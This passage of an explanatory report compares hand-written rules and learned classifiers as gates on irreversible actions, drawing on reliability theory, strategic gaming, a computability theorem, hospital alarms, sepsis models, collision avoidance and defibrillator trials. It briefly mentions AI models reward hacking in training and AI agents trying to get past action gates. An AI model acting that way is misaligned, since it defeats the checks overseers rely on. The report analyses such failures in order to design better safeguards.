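Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives approximately 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. If a gate takes no wrongful action in 3,000 trials, its rate of wrongful action is therefore below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A single wrongful action in those trials would raise this limit to about 0.16%. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a wrongful action, all resembling the cases the gate will meet in use. A gate that runs a million times a year at a rate of 0.1% would take 1,000 wrongful actions a year.

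For the most dangerous systems, testing would take impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, similar to what designers demand of flight controls. One copy of a system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait about 114 years for the first failure.

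Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement does not solve this problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Systems that decide rarely are an exception, and many gates on irreversible actions are among them. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure falls to 1.3 years. But that testing would require about 400 million realistic cases, each with a known right answer. The heart-rhythm contest, by comparison, had fewer than 40,000 labelled recordings.

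Specialists differ on how well software reliability can be quantified. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but accepts that it will not be practical in every case.

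These limits also apply to a written rule if people only test it from outside. People can avoid them by examining the rule's contents, but only if the rule is small enough. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that mathematically proving how a system behaves is manageable only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. A rulebook with hundreds of interacting clauses may be almost as hard to check as a network.

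An exhaustive check also shows only whether the gate follows its specification. The ICD that gave a woman six shocks in six minutes was following its rule. If a rule reads "block the deletion if the file contains customer data", its logic is easy to check, but the only way to find out how well the system recognises customer data is to test it on a sample of files.

### Gaming a known rule

People who know a rule can change their behaviour to get past it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, 2016) models this as a two-move game. The designer publishes a classifier, and each person then changes their own features if the benefit of a favourable decision exceeds the cost of the change. These changes don't alter the person's true category, even when they let a fraudster pass as legitimate. The designer tries to choose a classifier that will be accurate after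 everyone has responded.

Suppose a bank releases any payment with a trust score of 60 or more. Genuine customers all score at least 60, fraudsters score less, and anyone can buy extra points for a dollar each. If a released payment is worth 10 dollars to the sender, every fraudster who scores above 50 will buy enough points to pass. If the bank raises the threshold to 70, fraudsters would have to spend more than the payment is worth, so only genuine customers would pass, but those who score below 70 would have to spend up to 10 dollars to prove themselves.

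This remedy works only if fraudsters have no more to gain than customers. If a released payment is worth 100 dollars to a fraudster and 10 to a customer, some fraudsters can profitably raise their scores to nearly 160. A threshold high enough to stop them would also block every customer who scores below 150. The bank would then need to base its decision on something harder to fake.

Some people defend opaque classifiers because keeping a rule secret makes it harder to game. Rudin doubts that this defense generally makes sense, because a system that people can game was probably badly designed. A good credit score, for example, should be hard to improve except by becoming more creditworthy. Her argument works when the gate measures what matters, but it is weaker for fraud, where the gate usually has to rely on indirect signs.

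A more practical weakness of secrecy is that attackers can learn a rule by testing it. If a bank blocks payments above a secret limit between 0 and 10,000 dollars, a fraudster who halves the range with each attempt can locate the limit to within about 10 dollars in ten tries. A classifier that combines hundreds of signals has the real advantage of taking more attempts to map, but an attacker needs only one combination that gets through. Secrecy also prevents honest users and auditors from finding mistakes.

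How much these arguments matter depends on whether whatever the rule is applied to can adapt to it. A heart does not adapt to the settings of an implantable defibrillator, but people do adapt to rules, as a field experiment with a disclosed scoring rule confirmed. AI models in training also adapt, and can learn to earn a high score without doing the task, a problem known as reward hacking.

### Cases nobody foresaw

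Critics of written rules often say that no list of rules can cover every situation. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a precise version of this for gates that decide whether an AI agent's program may run. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The agent can write any program at all, with no limit on running time or memory.
- Whether a program is acceptable depends only on what it visibly does.
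- Every verdict must rest on finite evidence that a machine can check.

No rulebook can approve every program that never performs a forbidden action without also approving at least one that does, even if the gate can read the program's code and has unlimited time.

The proof builds on the classic result that no procedure can tell, for every computation, whether it will finish. For any computation, one can write a program that runs it and then deletes a database if it finishes. The program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes. Suppose a rulebook could certify every safe program. Anyone could then run the computation while searching the rulebook for a certificate that the matching program is safe. Either the computation would finish or the search would find a certificate, which would reveal whether the computation finishes. Since no procedure can do that for every computation,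 no such rulebook exists.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and deletes the database if it finds one. A rulebook that never certifies a harmful program therefore cannot certify this one, so the program searches forever and deletes nothing. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code.

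A time limit changes the result, because designers who care only about a program's first hour can run it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where it can do no harm. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than that on every program, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

The theorem limits learned gates as much as written ones, so it gives no reason to prefer a classifier. A neural network is also a program, so if it always gives an answer, it must be wrong about some programs. Adding randomness does not help, because a randomised classifier that was right at least two-thirds of the time on every program could be used to build an always-correct checker, which the theorem rules out. The two kinds of gate can still make different errors. A cautious rulebook refuses some safe programs, which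 causes missed actions, while a classifier may also approve some harmful ones.

The theorem concerns the worst case. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching the first 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but watching 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. Programs that defeat the gate rarely arise by chance but are easy to write deliberately, so the theorem matters most if the agent, or someone directing it, is trying to get past the gate.

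A gate can also approve a limited list of recognisable forms and refuse the rest, so it does not have to judge every program correctly. Linux does this with small programs that users want to run inside its core. Such a gate is less useful because it refuses some safe programs too. In Pérez-Acle's exhaustive tests on tiny model programs, a gate that refused anything containing the forbidden operation approved 72% of the safe programs with three internal states, but only 47% of those with five. A gate can instead let the program run and stop the forbidden operation when it is about to happen. Most gates on irreversible actions already work this way, judging a single shock, payment or deletion, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

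Written rules can still fail in situations their writers did not imagine. Pérez-Acle's theorem treats the forbidden action as a specified event and does not address how hard it is to decide what counts as harm. Learned gates at least produce an answer in new situations, but it can be badly wrong. Rudin describes a proprietary learned model that rated the air "good" during the California wildfires of 2018, while people were finding their cars covered in ash. In another case, a network that read chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment, not the patient's lungs.

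A list of approved cases makes unfamiliar cases easy to spot, because they match nothing on the list, and the gate can refer them to a person. A classifier doesn't flag unfamiliar inputs unless its designers add a separate test for them. A rule that consists of a single threshold doesn't flag them either. For example, an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) that treats on heart rate alone will respond to any signal that is fast enough, whatever the cause.

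### Errors that every copy shares

If a company installs the same classifier in 100,000 devices, an input that one device misclassifies will be misclassified by all of them. The same is true of a written rule. The ICD fault that caused six needless shocks was in the device's logic, so every device with that logic and similar settings had it too. Identical copies can have the same average error rate as different ones, but they can all fail on the same day. When actions are reversible, people can undo the damage and correct the gate. When actions are irreversible, people can use what they learn from the first failure to prevent others only if the copies don't all fail at once.

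Acting only when two different gates agree can reduce wrongful actions, but the size of the reduction depends on how often the gates err together. If each would wrongly act in one case in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will do so in one case in a million. If the second gate also errs in a tenth of the cases where the first one does, the rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Butler and Finelli examined the independence assumption for software that separate teams write to the same specification. They concluded that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates that matter, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it.

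A written rule and a classifier probably share fewer errors than two classifiers trained on the same data, which is an argument for hybrid gates. They can still both fail because of a faulty sensor or the same mistaken idea of which cases call for action. Requiring both to agree helps prevent wrongful actions, but it also causes more needed actions to be missed, because either one can block them.

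## Comparisons on recorded and simulated cases: patient alarms and aircraft collision avoidance

The most direct way to compare two gates' errors is to run both on the same cases. Hospitals have many suitable cases because their monitors and electronic records store the signals a gate would have used and what later happened to the patient. Aircraft collisions are too rare for this, so aviation engineers simulate encounters. In both fields the gate normally prompts a person to act, so a false alarm is less harmful than a needless shock, but a failure to alert can still lead to a death.

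### Alarms in intensive care

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a measurement crosses a set limit or a heart rhythm meets a written definition. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units at one San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six types against the stored signals and judged 88.8% false.

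One patient accounted for 45% of the checked alarms, so the exact figure depends heavily on that patient. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites false-alarm rates of 86% to 99.5% from other research.

The written definitions were often reasonable, but the monitor applied them to inaccurate readings. The alarm for a stopped heart, for example, sounds when the monitor detects no beat for five or six seconds. In the patient with the most alarms, the monitor undercounted beats because the heartbeat signal was weak in six of the seven available channels, although the signal in the seventh was strong enough to count them. Movements such as brushing teeth could also look like a deadly rhythm in nearly every channel. A nurse can agree with the definition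 of a stopped heart without knowing that the monitor is missing beats.

The alarm limits themselves caused some of the false or useless alarms. One patient had a known, persistent rhythm disorder and a heart rate of 130 to 135, at or just above the hospital's default limit of 130. The monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour over six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150, but nobody did.

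Even when an alarm was correct, the patient rarely needed treatment. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, the monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers, but only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. The alarms had low precision for detecting real episodes, and their precision for detecting episodes that required action was therefore far lower.

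The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, a public contest held in 2015, tested whether software could silence false alarms without silencing true ones. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* describes its 1,250 recordings, of which the organisers released 750 for training and kept 500 for testing. In each recording, a monitor had raised an alarm for one of five dangerous conditions, and experts had labelled the alarm true or false. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* lists the written definitions of the conditions. Extreme tachycardia, for instance, meant a heart rate above 140 for 17 beats in a row.

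The organisers considered silencing a true alarm much worse than letting a false one through, and scored the entries accordingly:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct decisions}}{\text{correct decisions} + \text{false alarms let through} + 5 \times \text{true alarms silenced}}$$

*Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that the winning entries silenced 88% of the false alarms and 8% of the true ones. When entries could use another 30 seconds of signal after the alarm, they silenced 80% of the false alarms but only 1% of the true ones. On 100 true and 100 false alarms, both results would give an accuracy of about 90%, but the contest's score would be 78% for the immediate decision and 88% for the delayed one. By that measure the extra 30 seconds were clearly worthwhile, but they would also delay help for a patient whose heart has stopped.

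The contest does not show whether learned methods work better than hand-written rules. One prominent entry applied physiological thresholds to heart rate and blood pressure, while another used a statistical classifier. All the entries estimated signal quality, which makes sense because many of the San Francisco alarms came from bad input. Because every recording contained an alarm, the contest could not test whether any method would catch emergencies that the monitor had missed. Hospitals have been slow to move away from thresholds. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes intensive care devices that still come with preset limits.

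### Scores that predict deterioration

On ordinary wards, where staff watch patients less closely, hospitals use early warning scores to find those who are getting worse. Britain's Royal College of Physicians developed the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which gives points for abnormal vital signs such as breathing rate and blood pressure. A nurse can add up the points without a computer.

Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, ran NEWS and five other scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They counted a patient as deteriorating if he or she died on a ward or moved from one to intensive care, which happened in 4.6% of stays. They compared how well the scores ranked patients using the AUROC, the chance that a score rates a randomly chosen patient who is about to deteriorate above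 one who is not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

They then set each score's alert threshold to detect roughly the same share of cases, counted per reading, as NEWS does at 5 points. The table omits a newer version of NEWS because it performed almost identically to the original.

| Score | Type | AUROC | Stays flagged | Deteriorations caught (of 16,693) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
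| eCART | Learned, proprietary | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| NEWS | Hand-built, public | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Rothman Index | AI, proprietary | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Learned, proprietary | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 |
| MEWS | Hand-built, public | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 |

The best learned score, eCART, caught almost as many deteriorations as NEWS while flagging 41,540 fewer patients. The Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available learned score, flagged more patients than NEWS and caught fewer deteriorations. The two learned scores differed from each other by more than either differed from NEWS, so a hospital can infer little about a score's quality from the fact that it was learned.

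At a stricter threshold, eCART caught 76% of deteriorations, NEWS 67% and the Epic index 54%. The typical warning time was 11 hours for eCART, 8 hours for NEWS and 1 hour for the Epic index. Even at this threshold, fewer than one in four of eCART's flagged readings came within a day of a deterioration, far too few to justify most permanent actions.

There are reasons to be careful with eCART's lead. Edelson and Churpek also helped develop it, as the author list of *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) shows, and AgileMD, the company with US clearance for eCART, appears among the affiliations on both papers. eCART also uses dozens of additional inputs, including the highest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours, which none of the other scores use. A hand-written points system could use those two quantities, but Edelson and colleagues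 didn't test one, so their results cannot separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of extra inputs.

The Epic index seemed to outperform NEWS in two of three earlier studies. One of those studies counted calls to the hospital's emergency team as deteriorations, and Edelson and colleagues point out that staff may have made some of those calls because they had seen a high Epic score.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

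Epic Systems, which makes the deterioration index, also sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. Hundreds of US hospitals had already adopted the model when it was tested independently. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

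The model's AUROC was only 0.63. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients. The model identified only 183 sepsis patients to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert could matter most.

Epic had reported much better results. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, attributed the difference to how each side defined the onset of sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and of little use to patients. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so the model could improve its measured accuracy by flagging cases they already suspected.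 *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The new version performed better in all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

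These figures are for whole stays, so one high score at any time before the onset of sepsis counts as a success. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and staff have to deal with each alert as it comes. Only 2% to 4% of high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours, and staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 of them to find one case. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the workload but wouldn't make an alert more likely to be right.

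The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could catch a very different share of cases. The new version also gives unreliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong, Currey and colleagues had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis patients, depending on the site.

They concluded that the new version outperforms simple clinical checklists for sepsis, but they based this on other studies and did not run a written rule on the same patients. The fairest reading is that a poor learned alarm became considerably better. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

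### An alarm that mostly followed one measurement

The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) is a commercial alarm that warns surgical teams before a patient develops low blood pressure, defined as an average arterial pressure below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for at least a minute. The HPI's developers started with more than 2.6 million combinations of features of the pressure wave and reduced them to 23. They reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.95 for predictions made five minutes ahead.

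Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, noticed that this result looked too good. At some thresholds, HPI seemed to detect more than 60% of episodes with no false alarms. They identified the choice of training cases as the likely cause. The developers took each "safe" example from the middle of a 30-minute stretch in which pressure stayed above 75 mmHg, while examples from before an episode of low pressure could have any value. Every example below 75 mmHg was therefore followed by low pressure, and a model could classify all of them correctly from the current pressure alone.

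They compare this to removing everyone under 60 from the group of healthy patients. A model could then predict illness for every younger person and never be wrong. The developers had chosen the test cases the same way, so the shortcut also scored well in testing.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen offered this as a hypothesis because HPI's formula is a trade secret and they could not inspect it. In one earlier study, HPI predicted low pressure with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.81 for current pressure, which is evidence against the hypothesis. They replied that the study did not describe its case selection well enough to explain the difference.

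Later comparisons support them. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024), in *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, followed 100 surgical patients and found that a pressure alarm set at 73 mmHg agreed with HPI's alarm 97% of the time. For predicting low pressure within five minutes, HPI had an AUROC of 0.89 and current pressure had 0.88. About a third of the alarms were correct with either method. *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* reports a similar relationship in critically ill patients, whose pressure was already near or below 65 mmHg by the time HPI crossed its alarm level.

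*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compares a learned alarm, HPI, with pressure alarms on 448 episodes of low pressure in 91 patients. HPI's advantage came from a timer, which is a written rule much like the one in an ICD. Its pop-up warnings were right 56% of the time, against 20% to 32% for pressure alarms set between 70 and 75 mmHg, but the pop-up appears only after the index has stayed high for 40 seconds, and the pressure alarms had no such delay. When low readings also had to last 40 seconds, the pressure alarms performed about as well as HPI.

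Patients may still be better off with HPI than with ordinary monitoring. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* combines several trials and finds that low blood pressure lasted about 16 minutes less when teams used HPI. But the trials compared HPI with standard monitoring, not with a simple alarm at 73 mmHg, which might have done as much.

*Continuous monitoring of relative blood volume allows real-time assessment of intradialytic hypotension* tested a model that predicted drops in blood pressure in kidney dialysis patients, mainly from changes in blood volume. Its AUROC was 0.77, about the same as the 0.775 of a single threshold on blood volume. The model did better than the threshold only after the researchers added blood pressure, heart rate and the speed of change, which raised its AUROC to 0.848.

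### Aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) estimates that jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. At 75 million hours a year, that is about one every nine years. Collisions are too rare to use for comparing two systems, so engineers run both through large numbers of simulated encounters.

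The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), in use since the 1990s, follows a large set of hand-written rules. It assumes that both aircraft will keep their present speed and direction. If they would then pass too close, too soon, it calculates what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended, allowing five seconds to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical space. It then chooses the mildest instruction that leaves enough. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the system requires 400 feet of separation and considers four instructions, from "limit your climb" to "descend at 2,500 feet a minute".

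Each step is easy to follow, but the actual system needs many more rules, such as when to reverse an instruction or what to do if the other aircraft's position is uncertain. Katz and colleagues report that changing any of these rules can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. Even small changes require extensive analysis. This became a serious problem as air traffic grew. TCAS now gives many unnecessary alerts near busy airports, and engineers have struggled to reduce them safely.

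Its successor, ACAS X, replaces most of that logic with a table of numbers. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) describes how engineers specify what they want and a computer then fills in the table by dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the end of an encounter. The table gives a cost for each possible instruction in each situation, and the system chooses the instruction with the lowest cost. In simplified form, the cost of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

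$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here *C* is the immediate cost, such as the cost of disturbing the pilot, and *P* is the probability that the encounter moves to situation *s′*. The last term is the cost of the best choice available in *s′*.

Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an instruction to climb carries a penalty of 1. Ten seconds before two aircraft pass, the chance of a near collision is 0.5% if the system stays silent and 0.1% if it tells the pilot to climb. The expected penalty is 5 for silence and 2 for the instruction, so the table calls for the instruction. Ten seconds earlier, there is a 10% chance that the encounter will become this dangerous and a 90% chance that it will turn out harmless. Waiting then has an expected penalty of 10% of 2, or 0.2, while an instruction has one of at least 1. The table therefore calls for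 silence, because every entry takes into account the value of waiting.

For ACAS X, people set penalties for events such as alerts and describe how aircraft and pilots are likely to move, and a computer derives a table of decisions from these. The system is neither a hand-written rule nor a learned classifier, because nobody trains it on past encounters labelled right or wrong. If pilots get too many alerts, engineers can raise the penalty for an alert and recompute the table instead of editing hundreds of conditions. Anyone with access can look up a single entry, but the whole table is too big to read, so people still have to simulate encounters to learn how the system behaves overall. ACAS X also considers several possible positions for the other aircraft, whereas TCAS relies on one best estimate.

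Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS's hand-written rules cut the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold when one of the two aircraft has the system. Engineers designed ACAS X to strike a better balance between safety and needless alerts, and Katz and colleagues credit its handling of uncertainty with improving performance. Regulators have accepted both systems as international standards.

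A system that is safer on average can still fail in new ways. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that looks for such failures by searching a simulator for the most probable route to a near collision. One version runs ACAS X and TCAS side by side and looks for encounters in which only ACAS X fails. The researchers used these methods on prototypes for the US Federal Aviation Administration and passed the failures on to the developers. This kind of search works on any gate that engineers can simulate, even if they don't understand its inner workings, but it can't prove that no failures remain.

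Both systems rely on radio signals to locate other aircraft, so both can fail when tracking goes wrong, and better decision logic is little help if the detected aircraft does not exist. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) notes that either system can issue a false instruction after a tracking fault, and that an aircraft may briefly treat itself as the threat. In one set of simulations, deliberately false signals triggered needless instructions from ACAS X in about 44% of encounters.

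### Outcomes that treatment changed

Recorded cases come from settings where someone was already acting on warnings, a problem that simulations mostly avoid. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) gives the best-known example. In the 1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network ranked the patients best, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for a simpler statistical model. But doctors were suspicious when a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

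In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. A system that sent them home on this evidence would have denied them the care that kept them alive. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and decided against using it on patients because they could not tell what else it might have learned.

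Caruana and colleagues later fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each risk factor and a few for pairs of factors. It ranked patients about as well as opaque models did, and doctors could see the asthma effect in a graph and correct it. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, since those patients had received the same care. Finding the error took a readable model and someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma. The readable model was still a learned one, so the case supports legibility more than hand-written rules.

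The same effect can distort a comparison between an old gate and its replacement. Suppose an old alarm flags 200 patients, 100 of whom would end up in intensive care without help. Nurses respond and prevent 40 of those transfers. The records contain 60 transfers among 200 flags, a precision of 30%, although half the flags were right. Suppose a new gate flags the same patients except for the 40 whom the nurses saved. On the records it has a precision of 37.5% and misses no transfers, so it looks better. If the hospital switched to it, patients like those 40 would go without help.

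Warnings can also bias the figures in the opposite direction. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and tested for infection. A sepsis alert might prompt a doctor to do both, which would make the alert look correct. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after hospitals installed the new model, which is somewhat reassuring. Rellum and colleagues handled a similar problem by excluding alarms that were followed by treatment to raise blood pressure, but those may well have been the alarms doctors took most seriously.

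Recordings also don't show what people would do with a different gate. TCAS's calculations assume that a pilot responds after five seconds, but a pilot who has had many needless alerts may hesitate. In 2010, a patient at a well-known US hospital died after a monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate. A comparison on recorded signals would have counted all of these alarms as successes, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue.

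## Randomised trials of automatic shocks and hospital alerts

Randomised trials can show how patients fare under different gates, which recorded cases cannot. The most informative trials concern the written rules in implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs). Researchers have also run randomised trials of learned gates on hospital patients, but these gates only trigger alerts that summon a nurse or doctor.

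### From a fast heartbeat to a shock

Doctors who program an ICD divide fast heart rates into zones and give each zone its own timer and treatments. One zone might cover 170 to 199 beats a minute, and another 200 and above. If a fast rhythm outlasts its zone's timer, the device can check its onset, regularity and beat shape before treating it. Dual-chamber devices also have a wire in an upper chamber of the heart, so they can compare the upper and lower chambers' rates. If the lower chambers are beating faster, the rhythm almost certainly began there, and the device treats it.

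In the slower zone, treatment usually begins with antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small electrical pulses that can end some dangerous rhythms painlessly. If the rhythm continues, the device charges and delivers a shock. In the faster zone, it moves to a shock sooner.

The best cut-off in a rule depends on what else the rule can measure. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks* reanalyses the OPTION trial. Significantly fewer patients with single-chamber devices had inappropriate shocks when the analysis counted only shocks for heart rates of at least 200 beats a minute, instead of 170. The cut-off made no difference for patients with dual-chamber devices.

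For years doctors chose low thresholds and short timers because, as *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains, they believed a device had to treat a fast rhythm quickly to prevent sudden death. An early challenge to this belief was the PREPARE study, described in *Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric and Congenital Heart Disease Patients*. Its researchers gave 700 patients more lenient settings, including a threshold of 182 beats a minute, and compared them with patients from two earlier trials. According to *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, 9% of the PREPARE patients received a shock in the first year, against 17% of the others, and no more of them fainted because of a rhythm disturbance. But the two groups had joined different studies, so something other than the settings might explain the gap.

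### What happened when doctors changed the numbers

The MADIT-RIT trial removed that doubt in 2012 by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to one of three ways of programming the device. None of the patients had yet had a life-threatening rhythm. Researchers followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

| Programming | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 | 250 or more | Patients given inappropriate therapy | Deaths |
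|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (514 patients) | Treat after 2.5 seconds | After 1 second | After 1 second | 20% | 34 (6.6%) |
| High-rate (500) | Record only | After 2.5 seconds | After 2.5 seconds | 4% | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed (486) | After 60 seconds | After 12 seconds | After 2.5 seconds | 5% | 21 (4.3%) |

If an episode at 185 beats a minute would stop by itself after 20 seconds, the conventional settings could treat it almost at once, the high-rate settings would only record it, and under the delayed settings it would end before treatment was due. An eight-second episode at 220 beats a minute could trigger treatment under the conventional and high-rate settings but not the delayed ones.

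Inappropriate therapy, meaning pacing or a shock for a rhythm that did not need it, is a wrongful action. The high-rate settings reduced the rate of first inappropriate therapy by 79% (hazard ratio 0.21, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.34), and the delayed settings reduced it by 76% (hazard ratio 0.24, interval 0.15 to 0.40). Much of the reduction was in pacing. The OPTION analysis of dual-chamber devices counted only shocks, which may be why the cut-off made a large difference here and little difference there.

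The death rate was 55% lower with the high-rate settings than with the conventional ones (0.45, interval 0.24 to 0.85). It was 44% lower with the delayed settings, but the interval, 0.30 to 1.02, just includes 1, which would mean no effect. These estimates rest on only 71 deaths in all, and a halved death rate is a surprisingly large effect for a change of settings. The American College of Cardiology's summary of the trial, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), calls the results "hypothesis generating".

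Nobody has firmly established why fewer patients died. The trial's researchers suggested that needless treatment had been damaging the heart, and the American College of Cardiology raised the possibility that pacing, which doctors had thought fairly harmless, was part of the problem. *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator* (2014) still described the cause as incompletely evaluated. Another randomised trial, ADVANCE III, compared devices that needed 18 fast intervals out of 24 with devices that needed 30 out of 40. The longer count led to fewer inappropriate shocks but did not significantly change the number of deaths. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* notes that it did not increase fainting either. The reduction in inappropriate treatment is therefore much better established than the reduction in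 deaths.

Appropriate therapy also fell in MADIT-RIT. The new settings withheld treatments that the old ones would have given, and a comparison on recordings labelled by rhythm would have counted each of these as an error. Yet the patients did not do worse, probably because many of the slower episodes end by themselves. Waiting had the option value that Arrow and Fisher described, because after a few more seconds it was often clear that no treatment was needed. In an editorial quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff urged doctors to wait for certainty instead of favouring quick treatment.

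The trial supports the idea that changing a readable number can have a large effect by itself. The high-rate group is the cleaner test because its settings differed from the conventional ones mainly in ignoring heart rates below 200 beats per minute and waiting 1.5 seconds longer above that. The delayed group also had different tests for harmless rhythms. Anyone comparing a learned classifier with an ICD rule should first make sure the rule has good settings. If the rule uses the conventional settings, the classifier could get credit for an improvement that changing two numbers would have achieved.

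Some doctors have set the threshold even higher. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only heart rates above 220 beats per minute. About 2% of patients a year received inappropriate therapy, and doctors attributed no deaths to the setting. The registry had no comparison group, so it cannot show that 220 is better than 200.

Being able to read the rules helped doctors fix the problem more than it helped them discover it. Cardiologists could always see the old settings, but kept using them because they shared the belief behind them. Once trials had undermined that belief, doctors could reprogram implanted devices accordingly. They still had to do so one patient at a time, and *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* points out that far more people had devices programmed before the trials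 than receive a new one each year.

### What learned rhythm classifiers have added

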